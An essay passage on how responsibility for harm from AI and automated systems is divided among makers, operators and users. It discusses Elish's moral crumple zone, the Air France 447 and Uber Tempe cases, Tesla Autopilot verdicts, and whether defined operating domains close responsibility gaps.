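Sometimes nobody deserves blame. If IDx-DR misses six patients in 50, the rate the regulator accepted, those patients need treatment and perhaps money, but it doesn't follow that anyone did wrong. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci therefore separate blame from three other kinds of responsibility: the duty to explain what happened, public officials' accountability to citizens, and the duty to prevent harm. A company can pay every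 victim in full and still be unable to explain why its model failed, which makes the next failure harder to prevent.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of a complex automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the nearest operator can take the blame for harm they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

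One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to take over at night with unreliable readings, and they stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Much of the public discussion was about their mistakes, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them when flying was hardest.

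A later prosecution shows how the law can concentrate blame on the operator. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car's safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them attentive.

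An obvious objection to Elish is that operators are sometimes at fault. Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and McGee could have left his phone where it fell. Calling every operator a crumple zone would excuse people who had plenty of time and information to prevent the harm. Her concept doesn't measure how much control a person had, so courts have to work that out from the facts of each case. For example, relying on Autopilot for ten seconds or less, as the driver at Delray Beach did, is a much smaller failing than reading a phone for most of a journey.

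The Key Largo verdict also shows that a court can divide the blame between driver and manufacturer. The jurors heard that McGee was looking for his phone and put two thirds of the responsibility on him, but they still held Tesla partly responsible. The British Act goes further for authorised systems by barring most charges against the user, which protects the person whom prosecutors could most easily blame.

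### Whether a clear domain closes the gap

A clear domain can close much of Matthias's gap because it lets people assign responsibility in advance without predicting what the model will do. The maker agrees to answer for harm under certain conditions, the user agrees not to use the system under others, and each can buy insurance, as the maker of IDx-DR did. If the runway system mistakes a new solar farm for a runway, it is still inside its domain as written, so the maker answers for the mistake even though nobody foresaw it.

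Responsibility is harder to assign at the boundary of the domain. Suppose the runway system warns the pilot at 200 feet that it has entered fog, and the aircraft hits the ground eight seconds later. Formally, the system had left its domain and the pilot was in control. A rule that moved all responsibility to the pilot at the warning would create the crumple zone that Elish describes, and a more precise definition of fog would only fix the moment of transfer more exactly. The maker should therefore remain responsible until the pilot has had a realistic chance to take over. The British Act does something similar by requiring the car to keep driving safely while the user prepares to take control.

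A clear domain can make matters worse if users can't comply with it. A maker could write "only when the driver is fully attentive" into the domain of every product, and almost any crash would then fall outside it. The condition is precise enough for legal purposes, but a driver would struggle to meet it for three hours on an empty road. Conditions like this shouldn't shift responsibility to the user unless the maker has shown that ordinary people can meet them or has built the product to stop safely when they don't.

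General-purpose models often have no defined operating domain. Someone who adapts one for a new job has to decide where it may run, and the AI Act can hold that person responsible as its maker. This is reasonable for a bank with its own testing department. A firm with ten employees that screens CVs with a general assistant could perhaps pay a fine, but it has no practical way to measure how often the model rejects good applicants. The developer is much better placed to run such tests, but it doesn't have to share what it knows if it has forbidden this use.
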